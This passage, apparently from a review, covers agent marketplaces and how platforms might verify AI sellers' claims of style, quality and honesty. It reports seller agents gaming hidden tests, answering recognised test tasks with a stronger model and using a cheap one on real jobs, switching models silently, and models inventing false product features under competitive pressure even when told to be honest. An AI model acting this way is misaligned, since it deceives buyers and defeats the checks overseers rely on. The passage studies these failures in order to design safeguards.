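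In a simulation where 40% of sellers tried to misreport their style, the payment rule reduced the average error in claims from 0.424 to 0.015. The simulated savings imply that buyers spent about 23% less on computing than in a market where sellers' claims were trusted. When the researchers trained real models, the saving in training steps was only 8.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1% to about 16%. That experiment compared the models each market would select and didn't test how actual sellers respond to the rule.

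The platform verifies style, which may have little to do with quality. A model could write exactly like a medical expert but recommend the wrong dose, and its seller would still receive the full reward for an accurate claim. Shen and colleagues say their market doesn't check quality, safety or where a model came from. Buyers need another way to find out whether the answers are right.

A platform could apply the same idea to quality by asking the seller of an invoice module what share of hidden invoices it will enter correctly. But the rule rewards sellers for predicting the measured result, so a seller that has gamed the hidden invoices earns most by truthfully predicting its inflated score. When simulated sellers had full control over the measured style, the market produced 69% of the benefit possible with perfect information, compared with 96% without manipulation.

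### Proposals that still need a test

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes adding a "trust layer" to today's directories of agents. Sellers would publish a success rate for each skill, with the test that produced it, the model version and an expiry date. Buyers could set tasks whose answers they already knew, or rely on an independent examiner's signed results. The directory would keep a record of past work and require new tests when the model version changed.

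The paper's main result is that buyers can tell honest sellers from dishonest ones when the cost of keeping up a false claim, *c*, exceeds the gain from it, *g*. Suppose a seller can't write a sound invoice module and offers one that games the tests instead. The module sells for 15 if buyers think it is sound but for at most 4 if they recognise that it is gamed, so *g* is 11. Faking the checks and losing later business would have to cost the seller more than 11. The checks must also be cheap enough for honest sellers, which earn only 5 per job.

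The paper's simulation confirms that overclaiming collapses once *c* exceeds *g*, but it assumes a value for *c* and uses no language models. Proxy gaming puts that value in doubt. A seller that can recognise test tasks can answer them with a good model and use a cheap one for real jobs, so passing costs it little. The seller can also change models without changing the version number, and only new tests or worse results would reveal the switch.

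Examiners can be dishonest too. The paper proposes that they publish reproducible results and post a deposit that they lose if an audit finds inflated scores. It notes that a seller and an examiner could still profit from colluding until buyers had seen enough bad results, and that fresh identities and sellers vouching for each other remain problems.

Tang and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, where a store publishes its own records of which fields each tool has returned. These records would quickly expose a tool that never returns a price, but it would take about 100 recorded runs of each to tell apart the two best Amazon tools in their experiment, which answered 92% and 83% of the questions. The proposal draws on 1981 work in economics by Grossman and Milgrom, who argued that when good sellers can prove their quality, buyers can assume the worst about those that stay silent.

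Nobody has tested whether buyer agents would choose better with such records, and sellers could game them. A seller could have its tool return a guess instead of leaving a field empty, or run the tool thousands of times on easy products. The store could check a sample of the values against the original web pages and count only runs by customers unrelated to the seller. It would also have to start a new record when a tool changed, though the seller might not announce the change.

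Tang and colleagues also propose testing models before they are used as sellers. A tester would give the model accurate product information and a reason to exaggerate, without mentioning honesty, and count the claims that contradict the information. In their four severe markets, the number of such claims passed the highest level seen in the mild markets within three rewrites, and no later than the round in which buyers' success first fell. A short test might therefore give an early warning.

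The result would depend on the seller agent's instructions, so one version of the test isn't enough. In one experiment, a single sentence asking for accuracy made Gemini sellers mostly honest. But Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested kept inventing features under competitive pressure, even when instructed to be honest, and 63% to 80% of what the models added was false. One of the pressure prompts told sellers to ignore generic disclaimers, and a vendor could give its agent the same instruction. A model that passes under neutral instructions may fail under a vendor's, so a platform would have to test the finished seller agent and repeat the test whenever its owner changes it. The test also wouldn't show whether the agent games the buyer's tests when it does the work.
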